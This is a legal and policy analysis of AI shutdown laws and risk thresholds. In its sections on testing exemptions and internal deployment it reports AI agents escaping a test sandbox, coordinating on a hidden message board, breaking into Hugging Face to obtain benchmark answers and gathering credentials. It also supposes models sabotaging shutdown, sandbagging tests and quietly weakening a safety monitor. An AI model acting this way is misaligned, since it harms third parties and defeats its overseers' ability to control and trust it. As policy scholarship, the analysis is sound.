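Under two existing American safety laws, how near a danger has to be depends on how long it would take to fix. The federal mine safety statute defines an imminent danger as a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious harm before anyone can correct it. The workplace safety statute also covers dangers that could kill or seriously injure someone before the normal enforcement process could remove them.

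An AI law could copy this approach by treating a risk as imminent when waiting for the ordinary process would probably lose the last good chance to prevent the harm. The test would cover the pathogen group in January, if there was good evidence of its plans, and a dangerous open-weight model just before its release. This seems clearly better than a test based on how soon people would die.

It wouldn't solve the problem of unlikely harms, though. A mine inspector has to find that the harm "could reasonably be expected", and a 1-in-1,000 chance probably isn't enough. Legislators could lower the required probability as the possible toll rises, as the Supreme Court did for mergers. In return, they could require more procedure, such as hearing the company's side before issuing an order. There is usually time for that if the danger is spread over a year.

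### Weighing benefits against risk

The FRONTIER Act uses probability and magnitude together in its standard for evaluating developers, but not in its shutdown trigger. Licensed evaluators assess whether the largest developers have achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both.

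We can apply this to the two models using the Department of Transportation's figure of $13.7 million for each expected death. Suppose each model is worth $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year, to its developer and users.

| Model | Expected deaths | Cost of the risk | Benefits over a year | Benefits over a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen model | 1,000 in a year | $13.7 billion | $7.3 billion | $140 million |
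| Escaped model | 30 this week | $411 million | $7.3 billion | $140 million |

The pathogen model fails because the cost of its risk is nearly twice the model's value. If new safeguards cut the risk in half, the cost would fall to $6.85 billion and the model would just pass. The bill doesn't specify the period over which to count benefits, so the escaped model passes easily if the evaluator counts a year of them and fails if the evaluator counts only this week's.

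An evaluator has to refer a model to the Secretary only if it fails the benefit test and poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The pathogen model fails the benefit test, but its risk isn't imminent on the narrow reading, so the evaluator would have no duty to refer it. The evaluator wouldn't have to refer the escaped model either, because it passes the benefit test over a year, even though its risk is imminent. The Secretary could still act against the escaped model without a referral.

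The benefit side of the comparison is also easy to inflate. A developer could estimate that its model has a 1% chance of leading to a treatment that saves a million lives. That is 10,000 expected lives saved, ten times the pathogen model's expected death toll. An evaluator would find this estimate about as hard to check as the 1-in-1,000 risk. Customers and shareholders could also receive most of a model's value while everyone shares the danger of an epidemic, and the definition does not require an evaluator to treat such a case differently.

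A more basic problem is that the test compares a model's total benefits with its total expected harm. If the pathogen model were worth $100 billion a year, it would pass with no new safeguards, even if the company could halve the risk for $10 million and save an expected 500 lives. Ordinary negligence law is stricter. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is negligent for leaving out a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Under Hand's rule, the company would have to spend the $10 million however valuable its model was.

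The July text doesn't appear to penalise a developer just for failing the benefit test. The developer has to tell the evaluator what it has done or plans to do about each recommendation, and then send the government the evaluator's opinion on whether that is enough. If the evaluator thinks it isn't, the developer can apparently keep running the pathogen model until someone finds that the catastrophic risk is imminent.

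## Leaving the threshold undefined, or letting an agency set it

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export control law to force Anthropic to withdraw a frontier model. The law did not require the department to find that the model's risks were catastrophic, foreseeable or imminent.

### The export-control order of 12 June

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department ordered the company by letter to cut off every foreign national, including its own employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied both inside and outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this a "global kill switch" and the first use of export controls to restrict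 access to an AI model.

The letter gave no details of the danger, and the two sides later described it differently. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic (reportedly Amazon) had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass.

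The legal basis was also uncertain. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it confidentially tell a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence uses by users from specified countries, including Russia and China. The order, however, applied to foreigners of every nationality and didn't specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

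It isn't clear that Anthropic was exporting anything. Someone who sends a prompt to Fable gets an answer but never receives the model's weights or code, and the Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can use the answers to train a copy. But according to the Harvard Law Review essay, the department's rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the country exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though people can reverse engineer that too, with effort. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, filed the first legal challenge on 23 June, according to War on the Rocks.

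Commerce lifted the controls a week later, after they had been in force for 18 days. The department had already let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, the department cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

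Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the department had at least a plausible legal framework for acting, but objects that no standard governed how it used the power. He calls the order a "standardless export letter" based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts, and argues that Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process. Anthropic says it wants something similar. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models two days before the letter arrived, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

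Without a defined standard, Anthropic couldn't look up how serious a bypass had to be before the government would act, and other companies still can't tell how much Anthropic had to improve before the affair ended. The R Street Institute points out that all software has vulnerabilities, and asks whether the government now has a kill switch for American laboratories whenever someone reports one.

The FRONTIER Act's definition would have changed the argument, because the Secretary of Commerce would have had to find that Fable posed a risk of harm above the bill's threshold. The cyber weapon Sacks described might meet that test, but a few known, minor flaws wouldn't. Because the bill excludes weapons help that is already publicly available, much would also depend on whether GPT-5.5 could do the same thing. Testers could probably answer that question within days. Under export law, it was only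 one of the points in dispute.

The definition could still have led to the wrong result, because the same words might have protected both models even if both were dangerous.

### An emergency without a number

A proposed British shutdown power defines its trigger without numbers. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed it as an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The campaign group ControlAI helped him, and describes its part in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Eleven other MPs sponsored the amendment: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent.

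Under UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), regulations could let the Secretary of State shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, during an "AI security or operational emergency". The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of an important computer network, and that the compromise posed a "catastrophic risk". This means a reasonable likelihood of causing or contributing to one of the following:

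- large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services
- significant degradation of the country's national security, defence or intelligence capabilities
- severe, large-scale harm to human life

The amendment sets no minimum size for "large-scale", which helps in some of the cases that the American texts handle badly. Nobody would have to count the incidents in the case of the escaped model that attacked ten hospitals. The grid failure would probably qualify too, because the amendment covers "operational" compromises as well as attacks.

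But the wording could also cover much smaller events. If a criminal used a chatbot to write the email that let him into a water company's network, an AI system would have "contributed to" the compromise. The minister could then consider closing the data centre that ran the chatbot, which might also store a hospital's records. A careful minister wouldn't do it, but the amendment doesn't require the response to be proportionate.

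The amendment limits the kind of harm much more strictly than the amount. It covers only harm involving a compromised network, so it would exclude a model that could help someone start an epidemic, even if ministers expected a million deaths. It is therefore a poor general definition of catastrophic AI risk, though a reasonable one for a cybersecurity bill.

MPs debated the amendment on 16 June alongside other proposals listed in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), but it wasn't added to the bill. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. He called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*.

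The government rejected the idea in September. The Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by*). Blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if people could still use or develop it elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). That objection is fair for a model running in Virginia, but less convincing for one attacking British hospitals from a data centre in Slough.

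Ministers have supported broad powers elsewhere. A government amendment in the House of Lords' *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) would let the Secretary of State order certain organisations, such as providers of essential services, to stop using a supplier's goods or services. The minister would only have to consider that a risk to national security "arises or could arise" and that the order is necessary and proportionate. This power seems broad enough to make an electricity company stop using an AI model, although it wouldn't stop the model from running for anyone else. The amendment sets no harm threshold and would let the minister withhold the reasons for an order on national security grounds.

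In October the government proposed another amendment, aimed at AI-enabled cyber risks. It left the details to later regulations and a consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the amendment would give ministers "very broad discretion" to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, with sanctions for those that don't comply.

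California's recommendations of 18 November raise the same problem. They consider emergency intervention, and the Bureau of AI replied, as the title of its response shows, that such powers need clear, testable triggers.

The state already has a general emergency law that sets no minimum number of casualties. A governor can proclaim an emergency when there is a disaster or "extreme peril to the safety of persons and property" from causes such as fire, flood and epidemic. That standard works fairly well for a wildfire, because everyone can see the danger. It would be much harder to apply to a model that has misbehaved only in a laboratory, because the public would have to trust whoever ran the test.

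### Who can change the definitions

Legislatures can also write a threshold into law and let an agency revise it. The table compares four approaches.

| Text | Status | What can change without new legislation | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Compute threshold, up or down; criteria for designating models | Parliament or the Council can block a change or revoke the power |
| SB 53 | Law | None of the definitions; a department advises the Legislature each year | Only the Legislature can act on the advice |
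| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Compute, revenue and spending thresholds, upwards only | Review every two years; at least 180 days before a change applies |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Which companies and technology the Act covers | Listed factors, plus any others the Secretary finds relevant |

The Kill Switch Act gives officials the most freedom. The U.S. House of Representatives text requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary must consider the burden on small businesses, the need to cover work relevant to national security, and what the technology can do, including how its developer makes the weights available. The bill does not bar the Secretary from lowering the thresholds. The Secretary could replace the computing-cost test with a capability test, which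 would fix several of the problems with counting operations, but could also write a definition that in effect singles out one unpopular company.

The FRONTIER Act's power contains a contradiction. In the U.S. House of Representatives text, officials must set each threshold at the level that best captures the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. These advances usually mean that a dangerous ability needs *less* computing. Take an ability that needs 10^26 operations today, and assume that the compute required falls by a factor of three each year, the slowest of the estimates mentioned earlier. By the first two-yearly review, it would need:

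10^26 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations

Under the bill's criteria, officials would then have reason to lower the threshold to about a ninth of its original level, but the bill only lets them raise it. They could do no more than publish a decision that no increase was warranted.

The restriction still makes some sense. As computing gets cheaper, many more companies will train models above 10^26 operations, and an agency might reasonably want to exempt those well behind the frontier. The sponsors presumably also wanted to reassure small developers that an official couldn't suddenly bring them under the law. But they could have allowed reductions in the threshold after a long notice period or with Congress's approval.

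An earlier version of California's SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators removed that power, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. The Department of Technology will instead send the Legislature reports with recommendations, starting by January 2027. To act on them, legislators have to pass another bill and the governor has to sign it.

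The European Commission can change its compute threshold through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council objects. They have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. The Commission's power to make these changes lasts five years and then renews unless one of them opposes it. Of the four arrangements, this seems the best balanced, because the Commission can adjust the threshold in either direction as the technology changes and elected politicians can stop it.

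None of the four lets officials change how much harm counts. The Kill Switch Act's yearly rules don't cover the definition of a "covered incident", and the Commission can't change the definition of "systemic risk", because EU treaties reserve a law's essential elements for the legislature. This is probably right for the number of deaths, which a legislature can set once, since fifty deaths don't become less serious when chips improve. But the list of dangerous scenarios goes out of date much faster, and no agency can add to it.

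### Why legislators might want to leave room

The best reason to leave officials some discretion is that legislation is slow. After the veto of SB 1047, California took a year to pass a narrower law. On the estimates above, the computing power needed for a given ability would have fallen by at least two thirds in that year.

Discretion also makes a law harder to game. American banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000, so some people started depositing $9,500 at a time to avoid the report. Congress responded by making it a crime to split up deposits for that purpose. An AI developer could similarly stop training just below 10^26 operations and make up the lost ability through distillation or more computing at run time. An official applying a flexible standard could judge the model by what it does, however the company arranged its training.

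The bank example, however, suggests a narrower solution. Congress kept the $10,000 figure and added a rule against evading it. A law on frontier models could do the same by covering any model whose developer structured its training mainly to stay below the threshold. Officials would have to prove that purpose, perhaps from internal emails, but honest companies could still rely on the number.

There is also a moral reason for flexibility. An official could act to prevent 40 near-certain deaths under a statute that said only "grave danger to human life", but not under one that set the threshold at 50 deaths. The vaguer law would sometimes produce the better decision, provided the person applying it was competent and honest.

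### Notice, equal treatment and politics

The June order shows what can go wrong when companies don't know the test. The Cato Institute (2026) criticised it for failing basic requirements of the rule of law: people should know the rules, the rules should apply to future conduct, and officials should have legal authority for what they do. Anthropic had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government and others before the launch, but it had no way of knowing that one narrow bypass could be enough to prompt an order. In its statement, the company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

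Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities, and Just Security found it unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic's. If a statute had required a written finding about a particular ability, competitors' models with the same ability would at least have been an obvious comparison.

The digital rights group EFF argues that the order was retaliation for Anthropic's earlier refusal of certain military uses, which had already put it on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's public celebration of the export order is some evidence for this, but a government seeking revenge had little reason to settle after 18 days. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in handling the problem had led to the controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered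 export controls on latest AI models*). Without a legal test to check the decision against, outsiders can't really tell which account is right, and that uncertainty does damage even if the officials acted in good faith.

An undefined power can also influence companies that never receive an order. On 26 June, two weeks after Anthropic's letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got approval for a broad launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that such requests are voluntary "in name only" once companies have seen what happened to Anthropic. An executive order of 2 June had expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

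The same think tank, a firm critic of President Trump, worries about a hypothetical case in which an administration secretly gives one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. But it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and it thinks a president may need a temporary power to restrict models. It wants that power to come with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to override an order.

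A precise threshold would make politically biased decisions easier to spot and harder to defend. It wouldn't remove the bias, since officials would still choose which companies to investigate first.

### How much Congress can leave to an agency

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, so a statute that lets an agency make rules must contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking one in only two cases, both in 1935. In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), it upheld a law requiring the Environmental Protection Agency to set air standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health". The Court said Congress didn't have to specify how much of a harm is too much. On that reasoning, Congress could probably let an agency decide how many deaths count as catastrophic.

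Some justices would like a stricter rule on delegation. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), three of the nine dissented when the Court upheld a delegation of power over telephone subsidies. A statute that just said "the Secretary may stop dangerous AI" would tempt them to push for one, and Congress could easily write something more specific.

The major questions doctrine is a bigger obstacle to using old laws for new purposes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it claims an unusual power of great economic and political significance. The doctrine seems to fit Commerce's order, which took a model away from what Anthropic described as hundreds of millions of people, under rules that nobody had used that way before. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that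 many members thought existing law didn't cover it. But the justices have disagreed about whether the doctrine applies to national security, so Legion LegalTech couldn't count on it.

The FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act would largely avoid this problem, because they grant the shutdown power explicitly. They would run into difficulty with *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), which requires courts to decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. If the Secretary of Commerce read "present or impending" to include a risk two years away, a judge who disagreed could reject that reading.

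*Loper Bright* also recognised that Congress can expressly authorise an agency to define a term. Courts then check that the agency has stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. The Kill Switch Act lets an agency define which companies and technology are covered, but not which incidents, so judges would ultimately decide what counts as "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". If legislators want engineers at an agency to decide that, they need to say so in the bill.

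Due process also requires fair notice. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court threw out the regulator's findings that two television networks had broadcast indecent material, because the regulator had changed its policy after the broadcasts. A company fined for failing to report a "serious" danger could make a similar argument if nobody had defined "serious". The argument is weaker against a shutdown order, since the order specifies what the company must do and the fines start only if the company disobeys. So a vague trigger for intervention may well survive in court even when it's bad policy.

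British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament for delegating too much, so the main check is political. A government department has to justify each new power to the House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, as DSIT did for the cybersecurity bill in its *Memorandum from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology*. The committee's response, its *7th Report* (2026), prompted Lord Clement-Jones to propose removing a minister's power to amend the future Act by regulation, known as a Henry VIII power.

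The clause he targeted would let the minister change the consultation and parliamentary scrutiny that apply to a code of practice. That is arguably more worrying than a vague word in a trigger, because the minister could weaken the procedure meant to keep ministers in check.

Judges could still review individual shutdowns. Under Sobel's amendment, they could ask whether the minister had "reasonable grounds". The government's own power over suppliers depends on what the minister "considers", which gives a court less to examine.

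### Fixing part of the test

American drug law is a useful model for combining a statute with agency judgement. Congress let the Attorney General temporarily ban a new drug to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety". The law required the Attorney General to consider three factors, including the pattern of abuse and the risk to public health, but didn't define the hazard by a number of overdoses. The Attorney General also had to give 30 days' notice, and the ban expired after a year, with one possible extension of six months. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *Touby v. United States* (1991).

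An AI law could use the same approach for new kinds of harm. Congress would set the minimum level of harm and the list of scenarios. If officials discovered a danger that the list didn't cover, such as 40 electricity companies relying on one faulty model, they could publish their reasons and add it for a year. The addition would then lapse unless Congress adopted it.

The expiry date matters more here than the factors. Lists of factors usually end with a catch-all, as in the Kill Switch Act, and an official can nearly always write a paragraph about each one. Once a measure expires, the official needs new evidence or an Act of Congress to continue it. An expiry date works badly only if officials can renew the same measure forever, which is a weakness of the FRONTIER Act's orders.

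Another option is a common hazard scale, which the *Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposed in November 2026. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act currently have developers identify their own thresholds for dangerous abilities, so one company's "high" risk can be another's "medium", and a regulator can't easily compare the two.

Nuclear power stations in the United States already use a scale of this sort, with four classes of emergency from an "unusual event" to a "general emergency". The operator agrees in advance which instrument readings and plant conditions belong in each class. When a reading passes the agreed level, staff declare the emergency without having to estimate how many people might die, and they have 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities.

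An AI version might look like this.

| Level | Evidence | Strongest response allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model shows a dangerous ability in tests, but its safeguards hold | Report to the agency |
| 2 | Testers get past the safeguards and obtain serious help that isn't available elsewhere | Restrict that ability |
| 3 | Someone is using the ability to prepare an attack, or the model has entered an outside system without permission | Suspend the model for a few days |
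| 4 | The model is likely to contribute to mass casualties unless someone stops it | Full shutdown |

On Sacks's account, Fable would probably have been at level 2, and the government could have made Anthropic disable some of its cyber abilities. On Anthropic's account, it would have stayed at level 1. On either account, officials would have needed evidence of an attack to justify taking the whole model away from everyone. War on the Rocks argues that the real failure in June was the lack of a trusted, standard process for testing the claim and choosing a proportionate remedy. A scale would provide much of that process.

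An AI scale would be harder to build than the nuclear one. Engineers know what a rising radiation reading means, but AI evaluators can't yet reliably measure "serious help" with a weapon. A single scale would also mix up how bad a harm is with how soon it could happen. The pathogen model and the escaped model from the last section might both be rated level 3, although the first needs months of work on safeguards and the second has to be stopped within a week. Separate ratings for severity and urgency would handle this better.

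Congress could write the response to each level into law and let the agency update the evidence required for each level as tests improve. Officials would then have some freedom to interpret new test results, but a level 2 finding could never justify a level 4 order.

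## Exemptions for research and testing

Much of the evidence about dangerous models comes from people trying to make them misbehave. A tester might tell a model that it is about to be switched off, then watch whether it sabotages the shutdown command. If it did so in 2% of 10,000 tests, those results would count as 200 dangerous incidents under a law with no exemption for testing, while a company that ran no tests would have none.

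Legislators therefore have a good reason to protect testing and somewhat weaker reasons to protect university research and unfinished products. Some exemptions depend on who is doing the work, some on whether the model has reached the market, and some on whether the behaviour happened in a test.

### Universities and non-commercial users

New York's RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they engage in academic research, as Gluck notes, while California's SB 53 has no such exemption. Supporters of an exemption usually argue that academics publish what they learn and can't afford a compliance department. A New York university that sold access to its model would presumably lose the exemption for that work.

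The exemption hardly matters yet, because very few universities could pay for a covered model. At the chip speed and $2 hourly price used earlier, 10^26 operations would cost:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) ÷ 3,600 × $2 ≈ $139 million

Research exemptions will matter more as computing gets cheaper. In California, a rich university that trained a model covered by the law might even count as a "large" developer, because the $500 million test covers all revenue, which could include tuition and grants.

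The U.S. House text of the AI Kill Switch Act exempts anyone who operates or offers a covered technology for "personal, academic, or non-commercial utilization only". This adds little, since the Act's revenue test already excludes nearly all such users. American patent law suggests that a laboratory could not claim the exemption by arguing that a prototype it never sells is non-commercial. In *Madey v. Duke University* (2002), a federal appeals court held that even a university's research can serve its business, for example by attracting students and grants, so the university couldn't assume that its research was exempt from patent claims. A company's work on its next product is much more obviously commercial.

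A model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous on a university's servers as on a company's. New York's exemption is tolerable because the RAISE Act gives nobody the power to stop a model for being dangerous, so its main drawback is that some reports are missing. Copying the exemption into a shutdown law would be a mistake.

### Models that haven't reached the market

The EU's AI Act is largely a product safety law, and such laws usually apply when a product goes on sale. A carmaker can crash prototypes on its own track without first proving that they are safe to sell. Similarly, the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before its developer places it on the market, though this exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act also excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research.

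It's unclear how far this exemption protects the largest general-purpose models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. But a developer may have to notify the European Commission during training that its model will cross the compute threshold, and the Commission's guidelines count a model's life from the start of its main training run. One of the Act's explanatory recitals says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", but also that the definition shouldn't cover pre-market research.

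The most natural way to reconcile these provisions is to read them as saying that a company planning to sell a model must manage its risks while building it, but that the law does not cover a prototype the company never intends to sell. That would be a serious gap, because a prototype can do harm without reaching a customer.

### The escape of July 2026

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that two of its models had broken out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and a research prototype that it never meant to release. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can attack software. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their maximum capability, and had put them in an isolated environment without direct internet access. The models found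 a way out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

The problem began well before the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, describes training runs in May and June for several research models, including the prototype. Agents, which are running copies of a model that each work on a task, found ways to message each other and reach the internet, although OpenAI had enabled neither in many of these runs. A team at the company noticed some of this in late May. When a security problem arose on 5 July, the leaders handling it didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its importance. Staff fixed the immediate faults and the tests resumed.

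The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm three days later. The agents had taken a limited amount of private data and gained control of part of OpenAI's research network. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models or datasets, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

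The agents were mostly trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents noted that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, and a few refused to take part, but others carried on.

Reduced safeguards and very hard tasks made the test useful for measuring the models' abilities, but probably also made an escape more likely. In a later experiment based on the same benchmark, OpenAI found that using the instructions and software from the public version of ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. This is a good reason for the law to pay attention to tests, and not to assume that a model is dangerous to customers because it escaped one.

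### Whether the escape was part of the test

Representative Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, cited the breach when he announced the bill, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Two weeks later he said Congress had to pass the bill this year because models were already hacking other companies, as CNBC's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) reports. But the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, so its drafters probably didn't have this case in mind.

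The draft legislation requires a "covered incident" to occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026) notes that the OpenAI breach might not qualify for a shutdown order because it happened during an internal evaluation.

The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that uses adversarial methods to find a system's flaws in a controlled environment simulating real-world conditions, but it doesn't define "structured testing". OpenAI could argue that the controlled environment helps distinguish red-teaming from other structured tests, so a test can be structured even if its environment fails to contain the model. ExploitGym had fixed tasks, a scoring system and a clear purpose, and most of the agents were still trying to solve those tasks when they entered Hugging Face's systems. On this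 reading, the whole episode was testing, and the Secretary of Homeland Security would have no power to act.

The government would reply that a test is structured only within the limits its designers set. OpenAI hadn't asked Hugging Face to take part, and the break-in happened on computers that had no role in the evaluation. The government could also argue that "other structured testing" means testing similar to red-teaming, which would normally include a controlled environment. On that reading, the exemption no longer covered the models once they left that environment, even though the test was still running.

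Both readings fit the words "outside of". If firefighters burn an old barn for practice and the wind carries the fire to a farmhouse, the farmhouse fire happens during the exercise but isn't part of it.

OpenAI's reading has slightly more support in the definitions, because the bill lists a controlled environment as an extra requirement for red-teaming. But companies often try out new models on a sample of real customers and measure how the models perform. If that counts as structured testing, a model could kill ten patients in a hospital trial and still be exempt. A court would probably prefer the government's reading to avoid such strange results. The sponsors' comments about Hugging Face might not help much, because American judges often give little weight to what a bill's sponsors tell reporters, and many look mainly at the text.

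Training a model isn't the same as testing it, so even on OpenAI's reading, a model that got around its restrictions during training in May might have caused a covered incident. The company would then have had 15 days to report it. If OpenAI became aware of the incident on 28 May, for example, the report would have been due on 12 June, about a month before the break-in. OpenAI could respond that one team's observation didn't make the company aware of an incident. That would be a weak excuse for a large company, but the bill doesn't specify whose knowledge counts.

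The government would also need to show that the models pursued a goal OpenAI didn't intend, which is hard because OpenAI had given them the goal of solving the benchmark. The August account makes this easier, because some agents stopped working on their own tasks and started gathering access and credentials for the group. The revenue test is worded unclearly, so OpenAI could also argue that the Act didn't apply because the prototype earned nothing and GPT-5.6 Sol had no sales in the previous calendar year.

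A shutdown order would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, which had already stopped the activity on its own systems. The order could still have kept the prototype switched off and required OpenAI to preserve the model's weights and records for investigators. OpenAI deactivated the prototype, but without a law nobody could have forced it to.

### How the FRONTIER Act handles tests

The FRONTIER Act has a much smaller exemption. The U.S. House text requires developers to report certain deceptive behaviour by a model, except in "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior". It has no such exception for a loss of control. Under the bill, OpenAI would very likely have had to report the Hugging Face breach within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, and state whether it involved internal use of a model.

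The FRONTIER Act's deception exception is better worded than the Kill Switch Act's testing exemption. Suppose a model deliberately fails a hacking test to hide how capable it is. The Kill Switch Act exempts this because it happens in a test, although tests are where hidden abilities matter most. The FRONTIER Act's exception doesn't apply, because the evaluators designed the test to reveal hacking and not deception. The company would have to report the behaviour if it met the bill's other conditions for reporting deception.

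But having no exception for loss of control could cause problems too. Researchers sometimes build a fake company network and give a model a chance to escape into it. If the model does, it has evaded the controls it knows about but never left the researchers' control. The bill doesn't define loss of control, and a developer that fails to report an incident could pay up to $1 million a day, so cautious lawyers might report every staged escape. A sentence excluding simulations that the researchers fully control would prevent this.

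The bill's emergency power has no testing exemption. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a test, but would first have to determine that there is an imminent catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach fits two of the listed scenarios: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading control. The harm was well below the threshold, so the Secretary would need evidence that another escape could do far more damage.

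Representative Suhas Subramanyam wants his proposed containment language to include explicit guidelines, because the current text only assumes that companies will contain their models. According to Kelley, Subramanyam also called in August for a committee to take up the bill in September, and he had joined other lawmakers in asking OpenAI for more information about the breach.

Guidelines would help if they covered more than isolating the test environment. OpenAI had already described its environment as highly isolated, but the models got out through flaws nobody knew about. The company estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It had such monitoring in July but wasn't using it on these tests. A rule requiring companies to monitor dangerous tests as they run would have been more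 useful than one requiring only better isolation.

### Research inside the laboratory

AI companies also use models for their own work before releasing them, or without ever releasing them, which is called internal deployment. For example, coding agents at OpenAI write software for the company. A company could reasonably describe much of this work as research, though it isn't a test, since the model is doing a real job on real systems.

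Some of this research may be riskier than selling the finished model. Suppose a company asks an unreleased model to improve the program that will train its successor. The model finds that a safety monitor is slowing the program down, so it weakens the monitor and doesn't report the change. No customer has used the model, but it has worked with the company's code and safeguards, and the weaker monitor could affect every model the company trains afterwards.

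A general research exemption would cover this case. The Kill Switch Act's testing exemption wouldn't, because nobody was testing the model, but that Act might not apply to a model the company doesn't offer to anyone else. In the EU, the company could rely on the AI Act's pre-market exclusion. A recital in the AI Act exempts a company's purely internal use of its own model only if that use isn't essential to a product or service for others. Regulators could argue that training the next product is essential, but the company would reply that the work was still research.

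American laws and bills are clearer about internal use. According to Gluck, California requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The FRONTIER Act would impose a similar duty and require licensed evaluators to examine internal use at the largest companies. Emergency orders under the act could also restrict that use directly.

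A quarterly summary is too slow by itself, though. The agents first gained unintended internet access on 26 May, about six and a half weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, so a quarterly summary could easily have arrived after the break-in. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that voluntary reports have proved insufficient and calls for mandatory incident reporting, with greater visibility into internal deployments.

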